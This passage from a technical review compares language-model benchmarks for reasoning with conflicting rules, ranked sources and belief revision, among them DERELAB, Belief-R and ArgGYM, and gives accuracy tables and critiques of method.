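Renaming the animals and actions shows whether a model depends on familiar words or remembers the published question. BoardgameQA's separate training and test vocabularies partly serve this purpose, but a model may have seen the published test questions too. DERELAB, a later test described in the next section, uses invented words. In BoardgameQA, a tester can replace "dog" with any other name, but replacing "Montreal" would remove the knowledge that the question requires.

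Changing the order of the facts and rules shows whether a model relies on position. If the rules usually appeared in the order the proof needs them, a model could apply them in sequence without searching. Adding irrelevant material, as BoardgameQA does with distractors, has a similar purpose.

Testing on new questions rules out memorized answers, but a model can still rely on shortcuts if the same generator produced its training questions. BERT scored near-perfectly on Alice puzzles it had not seen before, and its scores fell only when Zhang and colleagues changed how they generated the puzzles.

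Many models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so one changed answer after a renaming is weak evidence that the renaming caused it. Asking each version several times, as DERELAB does, shows how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, built a test around such changes. Its problems require a model to find contradictions, but they have no preferences. Each problem is a list of statements such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team", and the model must decide whether all of them can be true together. Each statement works like an if-then rule, such as "if Ann is not on the Blue team, Bob is on the Red team". A list is contradictory when a chain of these rules leads from some claim to its opposite and another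 chain leads back.

The researchers vary the order of the statements, the names and the amount of harmless filler. They also express the same problem in six settings, including teams, party guests and locked doors. In one family of problems, a single statement connects two otherwise separate groups and can appear early or late in the list. Its position does not affect the answer, but a model that has already reached a solution may have to revise it when the connection comes late. Another family repeats a problem with new names, so a model that recognized the repetition could avoid solving it twice.

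Across these families, Es-sebbani and colleagues found sharp changes in accuracy when they altered the logical structure, even when the problems stayed the same length and had the same surface statistics. An average over all problems would conceal this. Length had a large effect too. The table gives the share of contradictory lists that three of the models recognized as contradictory:

| Statements in the list | Llama 70B | OLMo 32B | Qwen3-Next |
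|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| 20 | 18.3% | 88.3% | 96.7% |
| 50 | 11.7% | 65.0% | 81.7% |
| 100 | 20.0% | 51.7% | 76.7% |

Llama 70B identified none of the shortest contradictory lists as contradictory, but it classified every list correctly in one family of consistent ten-statement lists, probably because it nearly always answered "consistent". The researchers also asked for a solution, meaning a way to mark each claim true or false that satisfies the whole list, and Llama 70B gave a valid one in only 1.7% of cases.

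OLMo 32B was much better at finding contradictions, but it too gave correct answers more often than valid solutions. On 15-statement lists in the consistent family, it judged every list correctly but gave a valid solution for 55% of them. A model may correctly answer "consistent" just because it found no contradiction, as it may correctly answer "unknown" just because it found no proof. Asking for a solution is a stricter test, and a computer can check the solution against every statement in the list. BoardgameQA's written proofs could provide a similar test for proved and disproved questions if a program checked each step, which the two F1 measures do not do.

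### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Checking a proof shows whether the text supports the answer, but not whether the answer depended on the text. The model could have chosen the label some other way and then written a valid argument for it. Similarly, the model that left the pelican out of its proof may still have used that fact in its internal computation.

The available evidence suggests that a model can answer correctly without a valid written argument. The 2023 models often gave a correct label after an invalid proof. Es-sebbani and colleagues cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues suggesting that performance can depend on reasoning text having the right form, even when its individual steps are not faithful. Qwen3.5-27B did almost as well on BoardgameQA with its long intermediate reasoning switched off, so it did not need that text for most of the questions.

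Written reasoning may still help models reach their answers. DeepSeek R1's lead on the deeper questions is hard to explain if its long reasoning didn't help. Long proofs require a model to keep track of many intermediate conclusions, and writing them down is one way to do that. Models may therefore depend more on their written reasoning as proofs get longer.

A tester can check whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning. In a model's correct reasoning about the frog, the tester replaces "R2 does not apply" with "R2 applies" and lets the model continue from there. If it still concludes that the frog builds the power plant, without correcting the altered line, the answer probably did not depend on that step. The groups of four frog questions allow another check that doesn't require editing the reasoning. When the attack is among the facts and the tester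 reverses the preference, both the final answer and the stated reason for it should change. If the answer changes but the reason stays the same, the model is using the preference in some way that does not appear in its written proof.

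## When ranked sources speak one after another

BoardgameQA puts every fact, rule and preference into one prompt, and the model answers once. In a conversation, the sources speak in turn, so a model may already have answered when a higher-ranked source contradicts its answer. Suppose a library's reading room usually opens on weekday evenings, today is Tuesday, and the head librarian outranks the caretaker. After each new message, someone asks whether the room will be open tonight.

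| New message | Effect on "the room will be open" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Yes |
| The caretaker says the room will be closed. | Weakens it | No |
| The head librarian says it will be open. | Strengthens it | Yes |
| The caretaker says again that it will be closed. | None | Yes |

The caretaker's claim changes the answer the first time because it is more specific than the weekday rule. It has no effect the second time because the librarian has already spoken. A reader who gets all the messages at once can read them in any order and still answer "yes". A reader who answers after each message has to change the answer twice and then keep it.

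### What a model carries over from earlier turns

A program that applies the rules can discard its old conclusion after each message and work out a new one from the current information. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) points out that a language model answers from a conversation that still contains the outdated information and its own earlier answer. The model may not work through the remaining evidence again.

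Outdated information can keep its influence for several turns. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on conversations in which a user changes a detail of a request, such as the time of a booking. After the change, a simple classifier that read the models' internal numbers could still identify the old detail at the point where the user had mentioned it. Its accuracy was 87% to 90% for the old detail and 89% to 94% for the new one, compared with 50% for guessing.

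The researchers also blocked access to each mention and measured how much the models' preference between the two details shifted. Right after the change, all eight models depended more on the new mention. Four turns later, four showed no clear difference, and the other four depended more on the old mention.

### Belief-R, an early test of revision

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a test called Belief-R in which each problem has two steps. In one example, the model first reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further statements:

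- If the library stays open, she will study late in the library. The expected answer changes to "she may or may not".
- If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library. The expected answer stays the same.

The statement about the library suggests a further requirement, while the one about textbooks only adds another reason to study. The test's main score averages a model's accuracy on the 1,074 problems that call for a changed answer and its accuracy on the 670 that don't. The best of about 30 models scored around 50%, which is also what a model would get by never changing a correct first answer. Models that more often changed their answers when they should have also tended to change them more often when they shouldn't have.

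Scores had not changed by 2026. Deveci and colleagues gave part of Belief-R to the same 12 configurations they had compared on BoardgameQA, and all scored between 48.2% and 50.6%. On the full test, Qwen3.5-4B answered 98.7% of the first steps correctly and 97.3% of the problems where the answer should stay the same, but only 2.4% of those where it should change.

The expected answers are open to dispute, so this result may not show an almost complete inability to revise. The answers come from human annotators, and Wilie and colleagues kept only problems on which at least four of five agreed. People tend to assume that she can't study in a closed library, but the question is what "necessarily" follows from the statements. In classical logic, the essay and the rule about essays are enough to establish the conclusion, and no further statement can remove it. A strict logician would therefore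 never change the answer and would score 50%. Belief-R's problems also include no ranking, so models aren't told that the new statement limits the old one. When models that differ widely on other tests all score about 50% here, the cause seems more likely to be a shared reading of the question than a shared inability to revise.

### How DERELAB builds its conversations

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) describes a later test that computes the correct answer after every message instead of asking annotators. A program generates a graph of objects, classes and properties connected by rules, then reveals it piece by piece. The objects have invented names such as Kitylu and Atool, so a model can't answer using prior knowledge of real things.

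Some conversations test default reasoning, in which a chain of general rules leads from an object's known properties to the property in question. A typical rule is that tools are generally made of titanium. The chains contain 5 to 10 properties in easy conversations and 10 to 20 in hard ones. Other conversations test inheritance reasoning, in which a class passes its properties down to its subclasses unless an exception blocks them. The classes form either a single line or a branching tree. In a tree, an exception on a neighboring branch should not affect the answer.

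After each message, the model answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" when asked whether the information supports a hypothesis, for example that the Kitylu is made of titanium. In the default conversations, it then answers a second question about whether the latest message strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or had no effect.

The program finds the correct answer by following paths through the graph. Information about the object itself overrides anything it inherits, and a more specific class overrides a more general one. If two paths conflict and neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown", so DERELAB's definition covers the kind of tie that BoardgameQA excludes.

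The default conversations also include disputes between ranked sources. The opening describes Expert A as generally more reliable than Expert B. In some disputes, Expert B denies a property that the chain needs and Expert A affirms it. In others, Expert B says that one of the connecting rules does not apply, and Expert A supplies a shortcut that bypasses that rule. If Expert B speaks first, the answer changes and then changes back once Expert A responds, as it did with the caretaker and the librarian, but if Expert A speaks first, Expert B's objection does not change the answer.

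The main evaluation has 900 conversations with 18,390 question turns, and about half of those turns are in the hard default conversations. Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models on it, one of them both with and without extended thinking.

To check how much the results depend on chance, the researchers tested eight models on 20 fresh sets of 30 conversations for each of two easy kinds, default reasoning and single-line inheritance. Each set was generated with a different random seed. Across sets, a model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 to 5.4 points, and no set was significantly easier or harder than the others. About 95% of the variation in scores came from differences between models and kinds of reasoning. The check covered overall accuracy but left out the hard conversations, the trees, GPT-5-mini and the model with extended thinking.

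### The bias gap

Sadhu and colleagues use the conversations to look for confirmation bias, which they define as accepting evidence that fits an earlier belief while resisting evidence against it. They compare two situations in which the model's previous answer was "yes":

- A confirming update strengthens the hypothesis, so the model should answer "yes" again.
- A defeating update overturns the hypothesis, so the model should switch to "no".

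The bias gap is the difference in accuracy:

bias gap = accuracy on confirming updates − accuracy on defeating updates

The odds ratio compares the same results as odds:

odds ratio = (confirming right × defeating wrong) / (confirming wrong × defeating right)

In the default conversations, GPT-5.1 answered correctly after 97.0% of confirming updates and 3.5% of defeating ones, a bias gap of 0.935. Its odds of a correct answer were about 32 to 1 after a confirming update and 1 to 28 after a defeating one, which gives an odds ratio of 891. A model that was equally accurate after both kinds of update would have a gap of 0 and an odds ratio of 1.

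| Model (default reasoning) | Correct after confirming updates | Correct after defeating updates | Bias gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0% | 3.5% | 0.935 | 891 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6% | 30.7% | 0.670 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1% | 20.3% | 0.668 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7% | 14.9% | 0.548 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 54.9% | 0.224 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4% | 90.7% | 0.088 | 18.1 |
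| Qwen3-32B with extended thinking | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.008 | 1.1 |

The odds ratio can be misleading when a model makes very few errors of one kind. Gemma-4-31B handles defeating updates far better than Llama-3.1-8B, but its odds ratio is higher because it almost never fails on confirming updates.

Extended thinking raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on defeating updates from 30.7% to 87.3%, but its accuracy on confirming updates fell by more than nine points. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, yet its gap was as large as Qwen3-32B's without thinking. Most models had smaller gaps on inheritance, where GPT-5.1's was 0.246 and GPT-5-mini's was 0.003.

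A model that answered "yes" to every question would have a bias gap of 1 even if its earlier answers had no effect on its later ones. To distinguish a preference for "yes" from a tendency to keep earlier answers, a tester needs turns on which the model has just answered "no" and new evidence restores the hypothesis. A model that keeps its earlier answer would stay with "no", while one that merely favors "yes" would switch and be right. Sadhu and colleagues exclude these turns from the calculation.

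### What the gap measures about ranked sources

The exclusion matters most for the disputes between experts. In the library conversation, a model that has followed everything answers "no" after the caretaker's first message, so the turn on which the librarian overrules the caretaker does not count toward the gap. The caretaker's repeated objection does not count either, because it should have no effect. Only the first objection counts, and on that turn the model has to follow a lower-ranked source that nobody has yet contradicted.

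Sadhu and colleagues report no separate results for source-priority questions in the main text or appendices. The headline figures combine them with plain negations and exceptions that involve no ranking, so GPT-5.1's 3.5% doesn't measure how often it lets a higher-ranked source override a lower-ranked one. GPT-5.1 might even do well at that, because the higher-ranked expert defends the hypothesis in the disputes the paper describes. A model that always answered "yes" would be wrong only on the turns between Expert B's objection and Expert A's reply.

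### Recognizing an update without revising the answer

GPT-5-mini labeled 95.4% of defeating updates as weakening the hypothesis, but it gave the correct new answer after only 20.3% of them. Sadhu and colleagues call this a "know-but-don't-output" pattern. They conclude that the model understands the evidence but fails to revise its answer.

A model might label an update correctly without understanding it, by labeling anything negative as weakening. DERELAB helps control for this by including negative messages that have no effect because they arrive after the hypothesis has already failed.

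| Model | Defeating updates labeled "weakening" | Negative updates without effect labeled "weakening" | Correct answer after defeating updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 95.4% | 7.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.1% | 83.9% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 78.6% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.3% | 12.5% | 3.5% |

Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B used the label almost as often when the message changed nothing as when it changed something, so they were probably reacting to the negative wording. GPT-5-mini distinguished the two cases, so its results are the best evidence of a real gap between recognizing an update and acting on it.

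Even when a model labels an update correctly, it may have inferred the label from its own answers. It answers "yes", "no" or "unknown" before it labels the update, so if its answer changed from "yes" to "no", it can conclude that the hypothesis must have become weaker. To test for this, Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order of the two questions for six models.

| Model | Defeating updates labeled "weakening": original order | Reversed | Bias gap: original order | Reversed |
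|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.0% | 26.4% | 0.088 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 88.7% | 20.9% | 0.082 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.3% | 41.4% | 0.670 | 0.816 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 73.2% | 28.8% | −0.007 | 0.259 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.5% | 53.3% | 0.224 | 0.305 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.0% | 34.9% | 0.597 | 0.840 |

When the models had to label the updates before answering the other question, five of the six recognized noticeably fewer of the defeating updates, and some recognized far fewer. Much of their apparent understanding had depended on answering the other question first. Those five models also labeled confirming updates less accurately, so the labeling question seems to be harder when it comes first, whichever way the evidence points. The bias gap grew or stayed about the same, and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had shown no gap before, now had a clear one.

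The reversed test did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama-3.1-70B, the two models with the widest splits. So it is still unknown whether GPT-5-mini recognizes a defeating update before it answers.

### Other explanations for the errors

In ordinary English, "weakened" and "yes" can both be right answers to the same question. A witness's doubt can weaken the case that a shop was open and still leave that conclusion more likely than not. DERELAB's instructions allow only one word per answer, so a model cannot answer "less certain, but probably still yes."

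The word "unknown" causes a larger problem. Suppose tools are generally made of titanium and titanium objects are generally heavy. The Kitylu is a tool, so a model asked whether it is heavy answers "yes". The model then learns that the Kitylu is not made of titanium. Sadhu and colleagues say that a defeating update should change the answer from "yes" to "no", presumably because the information no longer supports the hypothesis. Under BoardgameQA's definition, the answer would be "unknown", since nothing indicates that the Kitylu is light. A model that reasoned this way would label the update as weakening but answer "unknown" and be marked wrong, which would produce the same split that GPT-5-mini showed.

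Two other results fit this explanation. Sadhu and colleagues counted how often a model ended with its initial answer after the correct one had changed. GPT-5-mini did so only 2.0% of the time, so it seems unlikely that it kept answering "yes" after four out of five defeating updates. GPT-5-mini also answered 99.7% of defeating updates correctly for inheritance, where the instructions define "no" as meaning that something explicitly blocks the property. The instructions for default reasoning don't define "no". Inheritance may simply be easier, though, so this comparison isn't conclusive. A count of how many wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown" would help test the explanation, but the paper reports only the share of correct answers.

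*DeltaLogic* (2026), which changes a premise in a reasoning problem and asks again, also found both kinds of error. Small models sometimes kept their old answers and sometimes became uncertain instead. For GPT-5.1, the first error is the more plausible explanation, because it kept its initial answer in 43.3% of the cases where the correct answer had changed.

Park and colleagues found models making the opposite mistake, changing an answer that should stay the same. In one of their tasks, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, and the model chooses B. The tester then withdraws the priority. If B also has the highest score, B is still the correct answer, but ten open-weight models chose it only 46.7% of the time on average. When another candidate had the highest score, the models were right 93.1%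 of the time. Asking for a brief reason before the answer raised accuracy in the cases where B was still correct from 46.7% to 74.5%.

Both studies tested Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B, so a general tendency to keep earlier answers cannot easily explain the two sets of results. Park and colleagues also blocked the models' access to their earlier answer at the last position before the reply. This changed accuracy on the cases where B should stay by less than one point, whereas blocking the original evidence lowered it by about 12 points. The models may have rejected B because its priority was withdrawn, without comparing the scores again.

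In psychology, "confirmation bias" also has a wider meaning that includes how people look for evidence. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of bias when it tested eleven models on a task first used on people. The model sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, proposes other triples, learns whether each one obeys the rule, and guesses the rule. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and suspects "even numbers" shows the bias by trying only even triples, which can never reveal that odd numbers work too. In DERELAB the program chooses every message, so a model cannot seek out favorable evidence.

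A more direct test of revision would give a model the same messages both one at a time and together in a single prompt that leaves out its earlier answers. If the model failed only when the messages came one at a time, the conversation would be the cause. If it failed both ways, the cause would more likely be trouble with the rules or with the meaning of "no".

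## Tests that vary the principle of precedence

BoardgameQA settles every conflict by a preference between the two conflicting rules, regardless of how reliable the earlier steps are. A model that has mastered this method may not be able to use another. ArgGYM, which Deveci and colleagues released in September 2026, tests several methods. Each question states which method to use, and the method changes from one question to the next.

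### What the questions contain

Each question is based on a theory in ASPIC+, the framework that compares whole arguments. The theory lists premises, rules and preferences in arbitrary symbols, such as "ko9 => ls2", so knowledge of the world doesn't help. Some premises and rules are certain, while others are open to attack. One argument can defeat another in three ways: by contradicting an uncertain premise, by contradicting a conclusion reached by a defeasible rule, or by showing that a defeasible rule does not apply. BoardgameQA has only conflicts between conclusions.

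There are twelve tasks:

| Kind of task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Representation (2) | Translate a description into a theory; list every step that supports a claim |
| Analysis (4) | Give the status of several claims; explain why a claim fails; predict what an update changes; decide what to accept under different treatments of ties |
| Construction (6) | Add preferences that produce a required result; establish the opposite of a claim, with or without new strict rules (two tasks); defeat a claim; rescue a claim; defeat one claim while rescuing another |

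The fixed set has 1,440 questions. Each task has fifteen levels, two link principles (last-link and weakest-link) and two ways to compare sets of rules (elitist and democratic), with two questions for each combination. Higher levels generally have longer chains and more arguments that interfere with each other.

A program called PyArg works out the consequences of each theory. To check it, Deveci and colleagues ran a separately written program, Arg2P, on the same theories. The two programs agreed on the status of every claim in 11,400 runs. The programs differ in how they treat two rules with identical content, so the researchers rescored 625 model answers that this difference might affect, and three changed from wrong to right.

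### Working out which claims hold

In a status question, the model labels each claim as justified, overruled or undecided. A claim is justified if some argument for it is accepted, overruled if every argument for it is defeated, and undecided otherwise. The program first accepts the arguments that no other argument defeats. It then adds any argument that the accepted ones defend against all its attackers, and repeats this step until it can add no more.

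One level 2 question uses last-link with the democratic comparison. The lines that matter for four of its six claims are:

- vo8: ko9 => ls2
- hi2: gn5 => not-ls2
- mi1: ls2 => ik2
- ve8: mk7 => lq8
- hy5: lq8 => dv8
- Preference between premises: not-mk7 > mk7

| Claim | Correct status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| mk7 | Overruled | The opposite premise outranks it. |
| dv8 | Overruled | The argument for it starts from mk7. |
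| ls2 | Undecided | vo8 and hi2 lead to opposite conclusions, and neither outranks the other. |
| ik2 | Undecided | The argument for it depends on ls2. |

Other parts of the theory justify the remaining two claims, mo0 and ho7. The model gets credit for a complete answer only if it labels all six claims correctly.

The correct label for dv8 depends on how a test defines its labels. No argument supports not-dv8, so the label in BoardgameQA would be "unknown". In ArgGYM the label is "overruled", which means only that the arguments for a claim have failed, whether or not its opposite holds. ArgGYM's prompt defines the term, which avoids the uncertainty over the word "no" in DERELAB's default conversations.

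### Adding preferences to get a required result

Another task reverses the problem. The model receives a theory and a list of required statuses, and has to produce those statuses by adding preferences, without adding premises or rules.

In the burst-pipe case, for example, the anonymous post (p) leads through d1 and d2 to "the library is closed", and the newspaper listing (s) leads through d3 to "the library is open". Suppose p and s are now uncertain premises and the theory has no preferences. The two arguments tie, so both conclusions are undecided. The model has to make "open" justified and "closed" overruled.

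| Method | Shortest solution |
|---|---|
| Last-link, either comparison | d3 > d2 |
| Weakest-link, elitist | s > p, and either d3 > d1 or d3 > d2 |
| Weakest-link, democratic | s > p, d3 > d1 and d3 > d2 |

Under the last-link principle, one preference is enough to decide between the two conclusions. Weakest-link also compares the premises, so adding only the preference d3 > d2 would leave both conclusions undecided. An answer that is correct under last-link would therefore be wrong under weakest-link.

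PyArg adds the model's preferences to the theory and recomputes the statuses. A solution counts if it produces every required status, keeps the theory consistent and uses at most twice as many lines as the shortest known solution.

All the weakest-link questions for this task require a preference between premises, and models almost always fail them. Qwen3.5-27B solved 98.3% of the last-link questions and none of the weakest-link ones. No model scored above 26.7% on the weakest-link questions in any setting.

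*DeFAb* (2026) describes another test in which a model proposes a change to a theory and a program checks the consequences. The program also checks whether the change has removed conclusions that should have survived. For example, a new exception for penguins should not remove the conclusion that sparrows fly.

### Scores on complete answers

Deveci and colleagues tested 18 models with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 42 set-ups. The table gives the best result for seven of the models.

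| Model | All questions | Levels 1–5 | Levels 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4% | 88.1% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.9% | 76.7% | 49.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.3% | 58.8% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.5% | 48.5% | 23.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.0% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.4% | 40.6% | 10.2% |

The researchers did not test Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so other models available in 2026 may score higher than 82.4%.

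Models usually scored higher with more reasoning. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 61.5% at low effort to 82.4% at high effort, and switching on thinking raised Qwen3.5-27B's score from 31.5% to 39.3%. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly higher at medium effort than at high.

Giving a model more ways to solve a problem had mixed effects. Two of the construction tasks use the same theories and goal, but one also allows new strict rules, which make a shorter solution possible. When new strict rules were allowed, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 20.8% to 44.2%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 86.7% to 60.0%. The shorter solution also lowers the limit on answer length, so a solution that passes without the new rules can be too long in the task that allows them.

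### Mostly right and completely right

ArgGYM also gives partial credit. For status questions, the partial score is the F1 between the model's labels and the correct ones. If the model labels every claim once, this equals the share of claims it labels correctly. Qwen3.5-27B's partial scores on these questions averaged 88.7 out of 100, but only 35.8% of its answers were completely correct.

The gap between the model's partial score and its share of complete answers grows with the level. On levels 1 to 5, the partial score was 95.1, and 72.5% of the answers were complete. On levels 11 to 15, the partial score was 84.5, but only 10.0% of the answers were complete.

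Which number matters depends on what the user needs. If someone wants to know from conflicting notices whether one reading room is open tonight, a model that gets 88.7% of such judgments right will be wrong about one time in nine. Someone printing the opening times of six rooms needs all six to be right. If the errors were independent, the model would get all six right only about 49% of the time (0.887⁶), and when it made any errors, the user would not know which times were wrong.

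Deveci and colleagues calculated how many completely correct answers models would give if their errors were independent. The models usually gave more, so their mistakes cluster in particular questions. A user who finds one wrong conclusion therefore has good reason to recheck the others drawn from the same material.

In 19 of 20 set-ups, longer chains of reasoning lowered accuracy on individual claims, and in 16, undecided claims were harder than others. After the researchers controlled for these features, the number of claims in a question did not lower accuracy in any set-up. Asking about the rooms one at a time would therefore probably not make each answer more reliable.

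Formatting errors account for very little of the gap. Among 11,671 failed answers to the representation and analysis tasks, 82.6% contained at least one wrong judgment, and only six answers had the right content in the wrong layout.

### Last-link against weakest-link

Models usually did better under last-link than under weakest-link. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 92.9% of the last-link questions and 71.8% of the weakest-link ones, while Qwen3.5-27B completed 50.1% and 28.5%. Of the 42 set-ups, 39 scored higher under last-link, two scored zero under both, and one, with a very weak model, scored slightly higher under weakest-link.

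These averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Gemini 3.8 Flash: last-link | Weakest-link | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: last-link | Weakest-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the status of claims | 96.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% | 21.7% |
| Explain why a claim fails | 100.0% | 15.0% | 28.3% | 73.3% |
| List the steps that support a claim | 80.0% | 91.7% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Predict what an update changes | 95.0% | 78.3% | 53.3% | 40.0% |
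| Translate a description | 98.3% | 100.0% | 63.3% | 71.7% |

The first two tasks account for almost 13 points of the 21-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash's two overall scores. Weakest-link is not harder for every task or every model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did much better under weakest-link at explaining why a claim fails, and both models did better under it at listing supporting steps.

Weakest-link scores may be low because the model has to keep track of ranks throughout an argument, or because it uses the wrong definition. The sample prompts in Deveci and colleagues' paper name the method, for example "weakest-link elitist", but do not define it, so a model has to know the definition already. The name suggests comparing only the weakest element of each argument, whereas the ASPIC+ definition compares premises and rules separately.

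Gemini 3.8 Flash's results fit this second explanation. Its weakest-link score on status questions was 25.0% at low effort and 26.7% at both medium and high effort. Its score on explaining why a claim fails fell from 18.3% to 15.0% as effort increased. More reasoning would normally reduce careless mistakes, but it would not correct a wrong definition the model applied consistently. Adding the correct definition to the prompt would be a simple way to test this.

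Deveci and colleagues generated separate theories for last-link and weakest-link, so the main comparison cannot show how much the principle itself affects accuracy. The weakest-link theories may be harder in other ways. For example, they always require a preference between premises in the task of adding preferences. The researchers kept the two sets separate because theories that made good questions under both principles would have been an unusually narrow selection.

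They ran a small matched comparison with Qwen3.5-4B on the 120 theories from the status questions. They kept each theory and its list of claims, switched the link principle and worked out the new correct answers.

| Theories | Original principle | Other principle | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 written for weakest-link | 16.7% | 26.7% under last-link | +10.0 points (1.7 to 20.0) |
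| 60 written for last-link | 23.3% | 20.0% under weakest-link | −3.3 points (−15.0 to 10.0) |

Both changes favor last-link, but the second is a difference of only two questions out of 60 and could easily be due to chance. The comparison supports a modest effect for one small model on one task. No one has checked the much larger gap for Gemini 3.8 Flash in this way.

The choice between elitist and democratic comparison made little difference to the overall scores. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 81.5% with the elitist comparison and 83.2% with the democratic one. These similar scores are not evidence that models can handle both, because under last-link each argument usually has a single last rule, and the two comparisons agree when each set contains only one rule.

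### Different treatments of ties

A test can also vary what a model should accept when two arguments are equally strong. One ArgGYM task covers five ways of handling ties, including the sceptical and credulous approaches to cases like the Nixon diamond. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 98.3% of these questions at high effort, compared with 22.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15.8% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou, 2024), turned theories from defeasible logic into text and gave a few of them to GPT-4o. The model handled simple chains of rules well but had trouble with ties. When two rules conflicted and neither had priority, it did not seem to accept that a statement and its negation could both be unprovable. These were preliminary trials on small theories, so they do not give a reliable error rate.

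*LogicNMR* (Xiu, Xiao and Liu, 2022) tested whether models could apply default rules and revise their conclusions after updates. Fine-tuned models scored above 94.4%, but their performance dropped significantly on tests of generalization and of whether their answers could be traced to proofs. A successor, *MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025), used theories with several acceptable sets of conclusions and tested both sceptical and credulous reasoning.

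### Whether the tests measure one ability

If these tests all measured one general ability to reason with conflicting information, they should rank models in a similar order. Deveci and colleagues checked whether they do, using the same 12 set-ups as in the BoardgameQA comparison.

Their comparison includes two tests not yet discussed. *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) introduces about 95,000 questions on whether a subtype inherits a property from its parent type, such as whether penguins inherit flight from birds. *LogicBench* (2024) covers both classical logic and reasoning with defaults and exceptions.

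The table gives the rank correlation of each test with ArgGYM. A negative value means the two tests tend to rank the models in opposite orders. The last column gives the correlation recalculated from the published scores without Gemma 4 E2B and E4B, the two lowest-scoring models on ArgGYM.

| Test | What it covers | All 12 set-ups | Without the two lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-NLI | Whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an everyday inference | 0.82 | 0.68 |
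| LogicNMR | Default rules with updates | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LogicBench | Patterns of inference in several logics | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| BoardgameQA | Rules with stated preferences | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Multi-LogiEval | Multi-step inference in several logics | 0.17 | −0.18 |
| DEFREASING | Inheritance with exceptions | −0.38 | −0.02 |

With 12 set-ups, two unrelated tests would show a correlation stronger than about 0.59, in either direction, only one time in 20. Only the correlations for δ-NLI and LogicNMR are that strong. Without the two small models that do badly on most of the tests, ten set-ups remain and the threshold rises to about 0.65, which only δ-NLI exceeds. Much of the agreement between the tests therefore comes from those two models.

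Scores on ArgGYM correlate most strongly with scores on δ-NLI, which has no explicit rules or preferences and relies on everyday judgment. BoardgameQA is closer in form to ArgGYM, since both have explicit rules and preferences. General competence may therefore explain the link with δ-NLI better than a specific skill in ranking arguments.

The low correlations do not prove separate abilities either. All 12 set-ups score between 81.7% and 85.5% on LogicBench, and ten of them score above 91% on LogicNMR. When scores are this close, the answers to a few questions can change the ranking. Deveci and colleagues did not calculate a correlation for Belief-R because its scores hardly varied.

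DEFREASING's negative correlation seems to depend on how models answer one type of question. Its test set has five types, and Qwen3.5-4B scored between 92.9% and 99.7% on four of them but only 5.4% on the fifth, S-case. Such a low score suggests that the model consistently interprets these questions differently from the people who set the answers.

About 31% of the questions are S-case, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would score 69%. Most of the stronger models score between 70% and 76%. Gemma 4 E2B, which completed only 1.3% of ArgGYM, scored 83.0% on DEFREASING, so it must have given the expected answer to at least 45% of the S-case questions. Separate scores for each question type would show whether the small model is better at inheritance in general or only closer to the expected reading of S-case.

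## Whether training or an external solver fixes the errors

Researchers have tried to reduce errors on these tests by training models on many similar problems, or by having models translate the text into formal rules and using a conventional solver program to settle the conflicts. Either method can raise scores, but the gain from training may come from familiarity with one kind of question, and a score obtained with a solver may be a poor measure of how the model reasons alone.

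### Training on answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning with a checkable reward, a model writes several answers to the same question and a program scores each one. The training procedure then adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely, without anyone having to write worked solutions.

Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B in this way on ArgGYM questions, using 16 answers per question. A complete answer earned a reward of 1 and a failed one earned 0, except that failed answers on four of the analysis tasks could earn up to 0.3 for partly correct content. The procedure compared each reward r with the others in its group:

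advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

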